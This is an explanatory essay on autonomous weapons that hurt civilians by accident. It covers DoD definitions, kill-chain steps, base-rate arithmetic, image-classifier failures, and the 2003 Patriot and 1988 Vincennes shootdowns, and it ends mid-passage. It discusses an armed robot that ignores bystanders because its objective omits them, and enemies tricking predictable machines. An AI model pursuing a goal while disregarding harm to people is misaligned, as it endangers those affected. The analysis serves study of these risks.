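# Combat robots that harm civilians by accident and cannot break off a fight

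## What is a combat robot, and what does it mean to engage and to disengage?

A combat robot is an armed machine that carries out part of an attack by itself. Sensors find objects, software sorts them, and motors move and aim the weapon. Some combat robots are fixed in place to guard a ship or an air base, some fly, and a few drive on wheels or tracks. Critics mainly worry that they will hurt civilians and that nobody will be able to stop them once they have begun an attack.

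Both worries are easier to examine with an imaginary robot. It is roughly human-sized, carries a rifle, and walks beside one person, its master. Its makers have given it two orders, to eliminate enemies and to protect its master. No army is known to field such a bodyguard, but most of its parts already work in other weapons.

### The real machines closest to it

The oldest weapons related to combat robots are automatic defensive guns and missile batteries. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American warships, and Patriot, a ground-based missile battery, have modes in which a computer picks out an incoming missile by its speed and course and fires at it. Crews use these modes because a missile can arrive before a person understands what is on the screen. A person watches the system and can stop the firing.

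A loitering munition is a flying weapon that waits over an area, looks for a target and destroys itself when it strikes. The Israeli Harpy, for instance, circles until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives on the transmitter.

Small attack drones are the newest of the three. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine. A person selects the target, and the drone can then carry out the rest of the attack alone, including the final strike. A drone can also choose its own target near the end of its flight, when it reaches an area and its software selects one of the vehicles there.

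Phalanx and the Harpy look for targets unlike almost anything in civilian life, such as a missile travelling at several hundred metres per second or a military radar, while the bodyguard has to pick out people.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and remotely operated

The most quoted definitions come from the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying the individual target, or the specific group of targets, to attack. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls this definition of an autonomous weapon the predominant view and says the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch use variations of it. The paper also notes that the definition covers quite mundane machines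 that have existed for decades.

Yet Transformer holds that none of today's weapons is fully autonomous, because people still take part at some point. The disagreement is mostly about what "autonomous" means. Under the directive, a weapon that picks the target is autonomous even if a person switches it on and chooses where and when to use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that international talks have no agreed definition. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed the same lack of an agreed definition.

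A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and prioritise potential targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likens it to today's precision-guided weapons. A remotely operated platform is actively controlled by a person elsewhere. The term describes where that person is, so an aircraft can be remotely operated and also carry semi-autonomous missiles.

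For example, a small drone with an explosive charge might fly from a trench toward a tree line a few kilometres away, where an armoured vehicle is hiding. If the drone is autonomous, the operator loads a target profile before launch. This profile is the sensor pattern (shape, heat, movement, signal) that the weapon treats as a target.

| Decision | Remotely operated by hand | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
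|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to launch, and towards which area | Person | Person | Person |
| What kind of thing counts as a target | Person, by eye | Person, by eye | Person, in advance, through the target profile |
| Which vehicle to hit | Person | Person | Software |
| How to steer in the last stretch | Person | Software | Software |
| Whether to break off in the last seconds | Person, while the link holds | Person, if the link holds and the drone accepts the order | Person, only if the makers built in an override and somebody is watching |

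The Bumblebee belongs in the middle column. Other weapons are harder to place. Some "fire and forget" missiles lock on only after launch, and the Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous because the crew's tactics should make it likely that the seeker detects only the chosen targets when it switches on. If the crew fires the same missile into a crowded area, the seeker may well lock on to something nobody chose. Under the directive, an operator can select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as a model of tank. A drone ordered to hit "that column" is therefore semi-autonomous, and one ordered to hit any tank of a certain make is autonomous. "Enemies" is a far wider class than a make of tank, so the bodyguard is plainly autonomous.

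Journalists and officials often talk about "loops" instead of using the directive's terms. The Congressional Research Service explains how the terms correspond: a semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop", an autonomous weapon that an operator can monitor and halt has a human "on the loop", and a weapon with neither form of human control has the human "out of the loop". The directive classifies the supervised kind as autonomous because it needs no further human input to fire.

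US policy does not require a human in the loop, a fact that Horowitz complains officials and commentators keep forgetting. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service reads as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control. Official language in 2026 differs on the human's role. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June, a Pentagon official insisted that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, while the US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

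### The steps of an engagement

The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target. Soldiers call this sequence "detect-to-engage" or the "kill chain". In the narrower sense, an engagement is one use of force against one target, from the decision to attack until the impact, with two steps before it and one after.

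Suppose the bodyguard stands with its master beside a road at dusk, and a man comes round the corner carrying something long.

In the *detect* step, the camera and heat sensor register a warm, moving shape. Human influence on this step came earlier, when someone chose to switch the robot on in this street at this hour.

*Classify.* The software compares the shape with its target profile and returns a label, usually with a match score. If the long object is a rake and the label is "armed enemy", the result is a false positive, which is a person or object that the software has wrongly classified as a target. An operator with a live picture can still correct the label.

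In the *decide* step, a software rule triggers an attack based on the label, for example whenever the score passes a threshold. In a semi-autonomous version, the robot does not attack until a person selects the man as a target. In a supervised version, it shoots unless a person objects in time. In an unsupervised version, no person takes part in the decision. After this step, stopping the attack means interrupting one that has already started.

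After a robot fires a rifle, no one can call back the bullet. A missile or a loitering munition stays in the air longer, and some models accept a recall, an order sent after launch that makes the weapon abandon its attack. A recall requires a working radio link and someone who has noticed that the attack is a mistake.

*Impact.* Here nobody can intervene.

*Assess.* The robot, or a person with a screen, checks whether the man is down or crawling away with his hands raised, and whether the round passed through a wall. A person can still prevent the next shot at this point. A wrong assessment starts a second engagement against somebody who may now be wounded and helpless.

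How useful these openings are depends on how much time the operator has. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators step in and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An operator who needs four seconds to understand a picture cannot do that if the robot fires after two.

### Whom the law allows it to attack

The law of armed conflict classifies the people in that street by what they do and what condition they are in. A fighter is a member of an armed force or an organised armed group with a fighting role. Everyone else is a civilian, and is protected from attack except while taking a direct part in hostilities. A fighter who is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight") through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness is also protected, provided he does not resume fighting or try to escape. A man can therefore go from lawful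 target to protected person between two shots, even though he is wearing the same clothes and still holding his radio.

Three rules govern the attack itself:

- **Distinction** requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, so the robot may fire at a sniper on a roof but not at the family in the flat below.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack when the civilian harm to be expected is excessive for the military advantage expected, as when a commander would bring down a full apartment block to kill one sentry.
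- **Precautions** oblige attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians before and during an attack, such as holding fire until a bus has passed the gun position.

Harm to civilians that results from an attack on a military target is called incidental harm, or collateral damage. Under the principle of proportionality, the law limits this harm but does not forbid it altogether, so some civilian deaths are lawful. The Department of Defense places the duty of care on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon, not on the robot itself.

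### Three senses of disengaging

"It cannot disengage" can describe three different faults.

The first is a failure to stop an attack already under way. If the man by the road drops his rake and raises his hands, the robot has to hold its next shot. It has perhaps a second to do so, and needs sensors and software that can detect the change. The directive uses "terminate the engagement" in this sense, in its rule on attacks that a weapon cannot complete within its limits.

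The second is a failure to end a mission. The robot should stop looking for targets altogether because its master has reached safety, or because the hour for which its commander sent it out has passed. An order can make it stop, and so can self-deactivation, a built-in feature that makes a weapon harmless after a set time or event. The Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI include the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", which is closer to this second sense.

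The third is a failure to recognise that the fighting is over. When two governments sign a ceasefire or the last enemy unit surrenders, the street may look no different, and the same men may still be carrying rifles as they walk home. People learn of a peace through messages they trust, but a robot that identifies targets by shape and heat cannot receive such messages unless its makers build in a way to do so. A robot could pass every test of the first two kinds, obeying each order to hold fire and switching itself off at midnight, and still go out to fight the next morning after the war had ended.

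### Unintended engagements

An unintended engagement is an attack on a person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The US definition is a little wider and has changed once. The Department of Defense replaced the first version of its directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), with the current one in January 2023. A presidential memorandum orders another update, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September 2026. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new text since, so the 2023 wording is the latest known.

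In 2012 the term meant force "resulting in damage to" people or things that the human operators had not meant to target, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 text replaces "resulting in damage to" with "against" and refers to commanders as well as operators. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objects that "against" is narrower. On its reading, the policy would still try to prevent a robot from targeting a civilian, but would no longer try to prevent it from wrecking civilian infrastructure on the way to a proper target. A Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition.

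The objection is weaker than it looks, because Human Rights Watch cuts its quotation short. In both versions the sentence goes on to include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so excessive incidental harm still counts as an unintended engagement. The later version may no longer cover lesser incidental harm, but it is doubtful that the 2012 text did either, since the words about unacceptable levels would have been redundant if all damage to bystanders already counted. Both versions also refer to what people "did not intend", and leave unclear whether they cover a commander who was reckless, meaning one who went ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk.

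The two versions describe the causes of failure in almost the same words. The Department of Defense lists human error, faulty interaction between people and machine, malfunctions, degraded communications, software coding errors, enemy cyber-attacks or infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing (feeding the sensors false signals), decoys, other enemy countermeasures, and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Nearly half of these are deliberate enemy actions. The last can arise without an enemy or a broken part, when a robot works as built but meets something its makers had not thought of, such as a man with a rake.

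The standard for testing also changed. Tests once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated; since 2023 they have had to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do. Human Rights Watch also regrets the removal of a phrase about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", though the newer text still requires designers to guard against interference by unauthorised parties. Scharre (2023) points to a new requirement that the relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the technology, which he connects with the spread of deep learning since 2012. In 2012 the Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be incapable of choosing new targets by themselves when communications failed, but the corresponding paragraph of the 2023 text omits this requirement.

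The 2023 text also explains that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch responds that never engaging might be the right level for weapons that target people or work without meaningful human control. Without a ban, any army that fields such a weapon accepts some mistaken attacks in advance, and the directive gives no figure for how many.

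## Why would a robot ordered to eliminate enemies hurt people who are not enemies?

The number of mistaken attacks an army has to accept depends largely on what its weapon is designed to detect. A sensor can identify a missile by its speed, but no sensor can measure whether a person is an enemy, because that depends on which side the person belongs to and what they are doing.

### What a target profile leaves out

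The robot has to identify enemies using a target profile, which might be "adult, upright, holding a long metal object". Many people who fit that description are not lawful targets. Where the state has collapsed, for example, a farmer may carry the same rifle as a local militia member. A profile based on uniforms works better in a war between regular armies, but medics and chaplains also wear uniforms, and the law protects them. A profile can also miss lawful targets. Someone who directs mortar fire by mobile phone is taking a direct part in hostilities, but on camera he looks the same as a civilian making a call.

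A robot can also misjudge vehicles. Some anti-tank weapons search for the sound or ground vibrations of a tank, and Nathan Wood concedes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that they can mistake heavy construction or farm machinery for one. He also points out that Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for supplies, medical evacuation and assaults, so in that war a vehicle's type does not show what it is being used for.

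Wood nevertheless thinks that critics exaggerate the problem. Between regular armies, he argues, telling lawful targets from unlawful ones is mostly a matter of recognising objects, and machines can already recognise enemy uniforms, raised hands and a dropped weapon. Where fighters wear no uniform, he suggests the cautious rule of treating everyone as a civilian until they aim a weapon at friendly troops or protected people. That rule would prevent many mistakes, though the robot would ignore the man with the phone. It is also a much narrower order than "eliminate enemies", and it works only if the software can recognise a weapon. Wood himself imagines a small armed drone that mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Sent into a headquarters with five to ten civilian staff, it would probably shoot three to five of them. He argues that using it could still be lawful, since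 the alternative is a bomb that kills everyone in the building.

General-purpose AI models make comparable mistakes with machines. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) tested three models in a simulated drone defence, and each misclassified at least one picture of a civilian drone. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one hostile because of its "clear quadcopter design with propeller guards", a design common among toy drones. These are single examples from their makers' smaller models, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

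### A small error rate among many civilians

Suppose 10,000 people live in a town and 100 of them are fighters. The robot's software correctly marks 95% of the fighters as enemies and wrongly marks only 1% of the civilians. It then marks 95 fighters and 99 of the 9,900 civilians, so slightly more than half of the people it marks are civilians.

The reason is the base rate, meaning the share of fighters among everyone the robot looks at. The chance that a marked person really is a fighter is

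(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.49,

where the 0.95 is the detection rate, the 0.99 is the share of civilians in the town, and each 0.01 is either the share of fighters or the false-positive rate, which happen to be equal here. The same software gives very different results in other places:

| Fighters among 10,000 people | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Civilians as a share of those marked |
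|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | about 100 | 91% |

A maker who tests the robot on equal numbers of fighters and civilians gets the result in the top row and can truthfully advertise that 99% of the people it marks are fighters. The buyer may use it in a town like those in the third or fourth row. For even 95% of the people marked in the town with 100 fighters to be fighters, the software could wrongly mark no more than about one civilian in 2,000.

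Raising the match score that triggers an attack would reduce the number of civilians attacked, but the robot would also miss more fighters. The makers of a robot that must protect somebody may therefore prefer a lower score. The calculation assumes that the robot looks at everybody once and that nobody checks the results. A second look helps only if it can go wrong for different reasons than the first. For example, checking another frame may not help with the man with the rake, because if he looks armed in one frame, he probably looks armed in the next.

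### Harm that costs the machine nothing

The bodyguard could hurt bystanders even if its software never mislabeled anyone. Suppose it always chooses the action most likely to eliminate an enemy, and it has two possible shots at a sniper. One has a 90% chance of hitting him and endangers nobody else. The other has a 91% chance but passes through a queue at a bus stop. The robot takes the second shot because it was ordered only to eliminate enemies, so the danger to the people in the queue doesn't affect its choice.

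A designer writes down a goal and leaves out the many things that any person would take for granted, and a machine that pursues the goal as hard as it can will give those things no weight. AI safety researchers call this the problem of side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, classes harmful behaviour as an accident when it emerges because people "specify the wrong objective function", the formula whose value the machine tries to raise. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, quotes this definition in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), which argues that debates about who is responsible for an attack do not cover the full range of possible accidents.

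The obvious repair is to subtract something for civilians:

score = enemies eliminated − λ × civilians harmed

With λ at zero, the formula is equivalent to the original order. With λ at one, a civilian death cancels out an enemy death. With λ at a million, the robot will hardly ever fire in a town, because almost every shot there carries some risk to a civilian. The law does not set a value for λ, since proportionality depends on the military value of the particular attack, and a sentry is worth less than a general. The formula also subtracts only the civilians whom the software recognises. If a man's rake looks like a rifle, he is counted as an enemy, and killing him raises the score. People behind a wall are not counted at all, and neither is the family that loses its water supply when a stray round breaks the pump.

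Most weapons in use today do not compare plans in this way. They attack whatever fits the target profile, and the people who launch them have to consider bystanders. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) shows how autonomy makes that harder by comparing two weapons that home in on radar signals. A crew has to fire the American HARM missile at a known or likely radar, so it can consider whether that radar is in a city and who lives nearby. A crew launching a Harpy knows only roughly where radars may be, so it can judge the general risk of attacking radars in that area but not the risk of attacking a particular one, such as a radar on a hospital roof.

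### People near the target, and shots that miss

A robot can also identify its target correctly and still kill a civilian. A warhead that destroys a vehicle throws fragments well beyond it. Rifle bullets go through people and thin walls, and if a robot hits with 19 rounds out of 20, the one that misses can hit a bystander farther down the street.

A robot can also hurt bystanders because the scene changes between choosing a target and striking it. A loitering munition may choose a truck on an empty road and reach it just as a bus pulls alongside. The causes of failure that UNIDIR collected from an expert meeting include changes in the surroundings after launch and in whether lethal force is still appropriate.

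Smaller warheads and better aim reduce this kind of harm, but changes in how armies behave could offset some of the reduction. UNIDIR cites the theory of risk compensation, which holds that people take more risks when they feel safer. A commander who trusts his robot's aim might well send it into a street where he would never have used artillery.

### Conditions that differ from training

An error rate depends on the test conditions as well as the software. Modern recognition software learns from example pictures and can fail badly when the light, weather or camera angle changes. Three studies from 2026, all involving the Dutch research organisation TNO, give some idea of how severe these failures can be.

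Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, used a general-purpose image model to identify types of military vehicle, such as trucks and armoured personnel carriers, in 289 pictures cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. The same model was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third, a difference the researchers attributed to video quality. They were testing a way to find errors and had not tried to build the best possible classifier, so the figures are little guide to how a fielded weapon would perform. But an average over all three videos would have hidden the fact that the model was wrong more often than right in the conditions of the second.

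Detection, or finding an object in a larger picture, proved difficult too. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The footage was not public, so none of the detectors could have trained on it. The best scored 29.3 out of 100 for average precision, a measure that falls when software misses objects, reports objects that are not there or marks their position wrongly. On a stricter version of the measure, no detector scored above 10 on small objects filmed from the air, which is how people often appear in drone footage. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised one detector's score on aerial pictures from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered its score on pictures taken from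 the ground from 26.9 to 18.9.

The scores are low partly because some detectors found a tank but left the gun barrel outside the box, which would hardly matter in combat. The detectors were also civilian products without any military training data, so an army's own system should do better. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data remains essential.

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. It did substantially worse on real pictures of vehicles under branches, nets or special sheeting that also hides them from other sensors. The vehicles were mostly still in plain view, but the detector struggled to tell one type from another. When the researchers used image generators to paint artificial camouflage onto the training pictures,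 average precision rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. For the special sheeting it rose by only 4.4 points, even after they had tuned a generator on real examples.

So engineers can repair this sort of failure if they know which change to expect. None of the three studies measured how often software mistakes a civilian for a fighter. Liezenga and colleagues put civilian cars and battle tanks in a single class and note that a human operator would have to judge the threat. The 1% in the town example is therefore still an assumption, and the studies give no reason to expect it would stay at 1% in fog.

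Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), whose work Scharre describes, produced images that look like static or wavy lines to people but that a neural network identified as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Requiring high confidence before an attack does not protect against this kind of error. Older, rule-based software can also fail unexpectedly. Scharre recounts how all the onboard computers on eight American F-22 fighters failed when the planes crossed the international date line. The line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the code.

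An enemy can look for such weaknesses. Besides spoofing the sensors, he can study how the machine reacts and provoke the reaction he wants, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. A militia that learns the bodyguard shoots at people holding long objects can get a civilian killed by handing him a broomstick. Predictable behaviour helps the owner use the robot safely, but it also helps the enemy trick it, which is why UNIDIR doubts that a commander would want his own machines to be too predictable.

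### Repetition, and the same error in every copy

Even a rare error becomes likely over enough engagements. If each engagement has a 0.5% chance of harming a civilian, and a fleet carries out 500 independent engagements, the chance that none of them harms a civilian is 0.995^500, or about 8%. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 92%, and it passes 50% at the 139th engagement. On average, 2.5 of the 500 engagements would harm a civilian.

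The weak point is the assumption that the outcomes are independent. Identical robots run identical software, so if one of them mistakes a crutch for a rifle, they all do. Scharre regards this as a key difference from human soldiers, because thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same error in the same way. Soldiers do vary more than copies of a program, but they share training and habits, so the difference is somewhat smaller than this suggests. When Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, an Army investigation blamed a culture of "trusting the system without question".

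Shared errors change the odds of harm in a way that averages do not show. In the extreme case, there is a 1 in 200 chance that the whole fleet has a flaw that harms a civilian in every engagement. The average is again 2.5 cases in 500 engagements, but the chance of any harm is only 0.5%. If the fleet does have the flaw, it harms a civilian in all 500 engagements unless somebody stops it first.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose the robots harm a civilian in 10% of engagements in fog and never in clear weather, and 5% of all engagements take place in fog. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but an army that tested the robots only in clear summer weather would measure a rate of zero. If it then fought 50 engagements in one foggy week, it should expect about five cases of harm, and the chance of at least one would be above 99%. Because the robots run identical software, engineers who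 find the flaw can send the same correction to all of them. But they first have to learn that something is wrong, which may take a while if the robots' own reports say they hit their intended targets.

### Normal accidents

Each cause described so far acts alone. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that the worst failures of complicated technology come from several small faults that combine in a way nobody foresaw. He thought such accidents were unavoidable in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in hidden ways, and tightly coupled, meaning that one fault leads to the next before anyone can step in.

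Scharre's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Then a relief valve stuck open, and its warning light also failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the stuck relief valve.

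Scharre applies the argument to weapons, using the Patriot missile system as his example. On 24 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft was not working properly, a defect known from exercises, and the operator accepted the computer's classification. The battery shot down the Tornado and killed its crew. Scharre thinks any one or two of these three failures would have been manageable. Nine days later, a Patriot battery detected a missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready", unaware or forgetting that it was set to fire automatically. It launched a missile that destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Army investigators never established why the missile homed in on that aircraft.

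The Patriots fired in only 11 engagements during the invasion, and two of those, or 18%, struck friendly aircraft. As a share of the opportunities for error, though, the rate was tiny. Sixty batteries were deployed while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon advisory panel estimated that a Patriot could have mistaken a friend for a target on millions of occasions. As in the town, the error rate was low, but the system encountered a very large number of people who were not the enemy. The dead were allied airmen, but the same mechanism could have killed people on an airliner.

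Researchers who study "high reliability" organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, are more optimistic. They hold that constant training and a preoccupation with failure can make even very hazardous technology extremely safe. UNIDIR compares the two theories and doubts that the optimistic one applies to autonomous weapons. Crews can hardly keep watch over a machine that is out of contact, and a commander who wants to surprise the enemy may prefer radio silence to supervision. Backup systems may not solve the problem either, since every added part can interact with the others. UNIDIR also notes that Google had tested its self-driving cars over more than two million kilometres of real roads by 2016, and still wanted considerably more testing before putting them into production. A comparable test for a weapon is hard to imagine, because it would have to take place in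 a real war.

Perrow's argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises zero accidents, but it is less useful for predicting how many there will be. Scharre says the rate often cannot be known in advance, and accidents that are "inevitable over a long enough time" could happen once a month or once in a thousand years.

### How far "inevitably" holds

The arithmetic supports the pessimists up to a point. If every engagement carries the same chance *p* of harming a civilian, the chance of at least one case in *n* engagements is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For any *p* above zero, this approaches certainty as *n* grows. But wars have a finite number of engagements. At one chance in 100,000 per engagement, the total risk is about 0.5% over the fleet's 500 engagements and would reach 92% after about 250,000.

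*p* can also change over time. If it starts at 0.5% and engineers halve it after every 100 engagements, the expected number of cases never exceeds one, however long the fighting lasts, and the chance of at least one case levels off at about 63%. An enemy who keeps inventing new tricks raises *p*.

How often an autonomous weapon harms civilians by mistake depends mostly on where it is, what it attacks and how long it searches. Scharre judged in 2016 that autonomous weapons could probably operate lawfully where there are no civilians, such as under the sea, if they attacked only military vehicles and had tight limits on time and space. He considers weapons that target people more dangerous to civilians than weapons that target tanks or radars. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, while a Harpy drone can search for more than two and a half hours, which gives it far more time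 to come across something that only resembles a target.

A gun that defends a ship against missiles on the open sea is much less likely to mistake a civilian for an enemy than the bodyguard in the town. Suppose 20 civilian aircraft a day come within range of the gun, and its software mistakes one in ten million for a missile (both figures are invented). Such a low error rate is conceivable because airliners are much slower and larger than missiles. Over a year, in which 7,300 aircraft pass, the chance of even one mistake is about 0.07%. The bodyguard, with its 1% error rate, marks 99 civilians the first time it looks at everyone in town. Software twenty times better would still mark about five, and the order to eliminate enemies doesn't limit the robot to one round of looking.

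## Does the order to protect its master add to the danger?

The order to protect its master makes the robot more dangerous to people who come close. The robot may have only a few seconds to stop a killer, and if it fails, the master dies. The clearest evidence of an attack, such as a raised weapon, also tends to come last. A designer who takes the order seriously will therefore let the robot fire on weaker evidence. On its own, the order is still narrower than an order to eliminate enemies, because it gives the robot no reason to search a town for fighters and lets it ignore an armed man who is walking away. The bodyguard has both orders, so it searches for enemies and also needs less evidence before it shoots.

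### How sure the robot has to be

Suppose the robot estimates a probability *p* that an approaching person is about to kill its master. If it fires and the person was harmless, the loss is L_b, the value its makers place on a bystander's life. If it holds fire and the person was an attacker, the loss is L_m, the value they place on the master's life. On average, firing costs (1 − p) × L_b and holding fire costs p × L_m. Firing is the cheaper choice when

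p × L_m > (1 − p) × L_b,

which rearranges to

p > L_b / (L_b + L_m).

If the makers value the master's life and a bystander's equally, the robot fires when an attack is more likely than not. If the master counts five times as much as a bystander, the robot fires once the probability of an attack passes about 17%. At twenty times as much, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and a robot firing at people who were each exactly that likely to attack would, on average, shoot twenty harmless people for every attacker it stopped.

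Suppose a man runs towards the master at dusk, and one in 100 people who run at the master means to kill him. That is 1%, so the robot holds fire. Then its camera picks up a long dark object in the man's hand. If attackers carry such an object six times as often as harmless runners do, the odds of an attack rise from 1 to 99 to 6 to 99, which makes *p* equal to 6/105, or 5.7%. The robot shoots him, although about 94 of every 100 people who look like this are harmless, such as a neighbour with an umbrella hurrying to get out of the rain.

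The formula assumes that a real attacker will always kill the master if the robot holds fire, and that a shot will always save him. If the attacker would succeed only half the time, and a shot would prevent only half of those deaths, the master's effective weight falls from 20 to 5 and the threshold rises to 17%.

It also compares firing now with never firing, and leaves out waiting. A man running at five metres per second needs four seconds to cover 20 metres. Suppose one more second would show for certain what he is holding, but a shot fired then would fail to save the master one time in ten. The expected loss from waiting is 0.057 × 0.1 × 20, or about 0.11 of a bystander's life, compared with 0.94 from firing at once. Even with the master's life weighted at twenty to one, the robot should wait unless the delay would make its shot fail more than about 82% of the time. The heavy weighting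 is most dangerous when the robot has no time to look again, or when its designers have not made looking again an option.

Soldiers who defend themselves make similar judgements. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, describes an American observation post in Afghanistan that had been attacked every day for a week. In May 2011 the soldiers saw a group digging and moving rocks near an old firing position, and one of the group appeared to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. The group were girls cutting grass with metal sickles, and the attack killed one and wounded four. CNA also reports that as the insurgency in Iraq grew, most civilian casualties there came from shootings at checkpoints and around convoys, where troops had to judge whether an approaching vehicle was a threat.

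### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Crews of the Patriot missile system face the same choice with far more lives at stake. Lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) roughly estimate that a missile that gets through could kill thousands, while a mistaken launch at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. With losses of 1,000 and 10, the threshold for firing is about a 1% chance that the object is a missile, so a crew that accepted those figures should fire even if the object was 98% likely to be friendly.

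During the invasion of Iraq, the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), the Pentagon's advisory panel, points out that they had no assigned role against aircraft. They could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar, and that self-defence role led to the loss of the British Tornado. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) puts the shootdown in the early hours of 23 March local time, a day before the date Scharre gives.

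The Patriot's computer tracked the Tornado and labelled it an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The computer's criteria covered many types of such missile from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had, and the Tornado met them as it started its descent to land. The system queried the jet's identification equipment and got no reply. The crew then had about a minute to decide whether to launch. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. The board of inquiry thought the label would probably have changed if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing.

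The crew also had little information to check the label against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used, and the Tornado's own transponder had probably lost power without a warning in the cockpit.

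A person had less say in the loss of the American F/A-18, because that battery was set to fire automatically. According to CNA, the system misclassified the jet itself as a ballistic missile headed for the area the battery was defending, while Scharre describes a false signal. An early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly, but the operator did not examine the track before making the launchers ready, and the computer started the launch.

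Neither battery's crew seems to have calculated a probability. The crews' readiness to fire came from broad criteria, training and the choice of mode. The makers of a bodyguard robot would set its threshold in much the same way, long before anyone ran towards its master.

The Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine caused damage or loss of life, so the Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success. But coalition aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every enemy missile. The panel found that the "largely automatic" procedure, though necessary in a heavy missile attack, was a poor match for those conditions, and it recommended giving operators more control. It also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which the mistake went in the other direction and an American aircraft fired on a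 Patriot battery that it took for an enemy missile site.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, an airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. A year earlier, two Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the frigate *Stark*, which had not defended itself, so American captains in the Gulf had good reason to fear waiting too long to fire.

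The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Aegis tracked the airliner automatically and correctly recorded that it was climbing. But according to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, sailors told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. One sailor had also linked the airliner to an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably because his equipment had picked up a signal from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, an airport that military planes also used. The screens showed altitude as a number, so sailors had to compare readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

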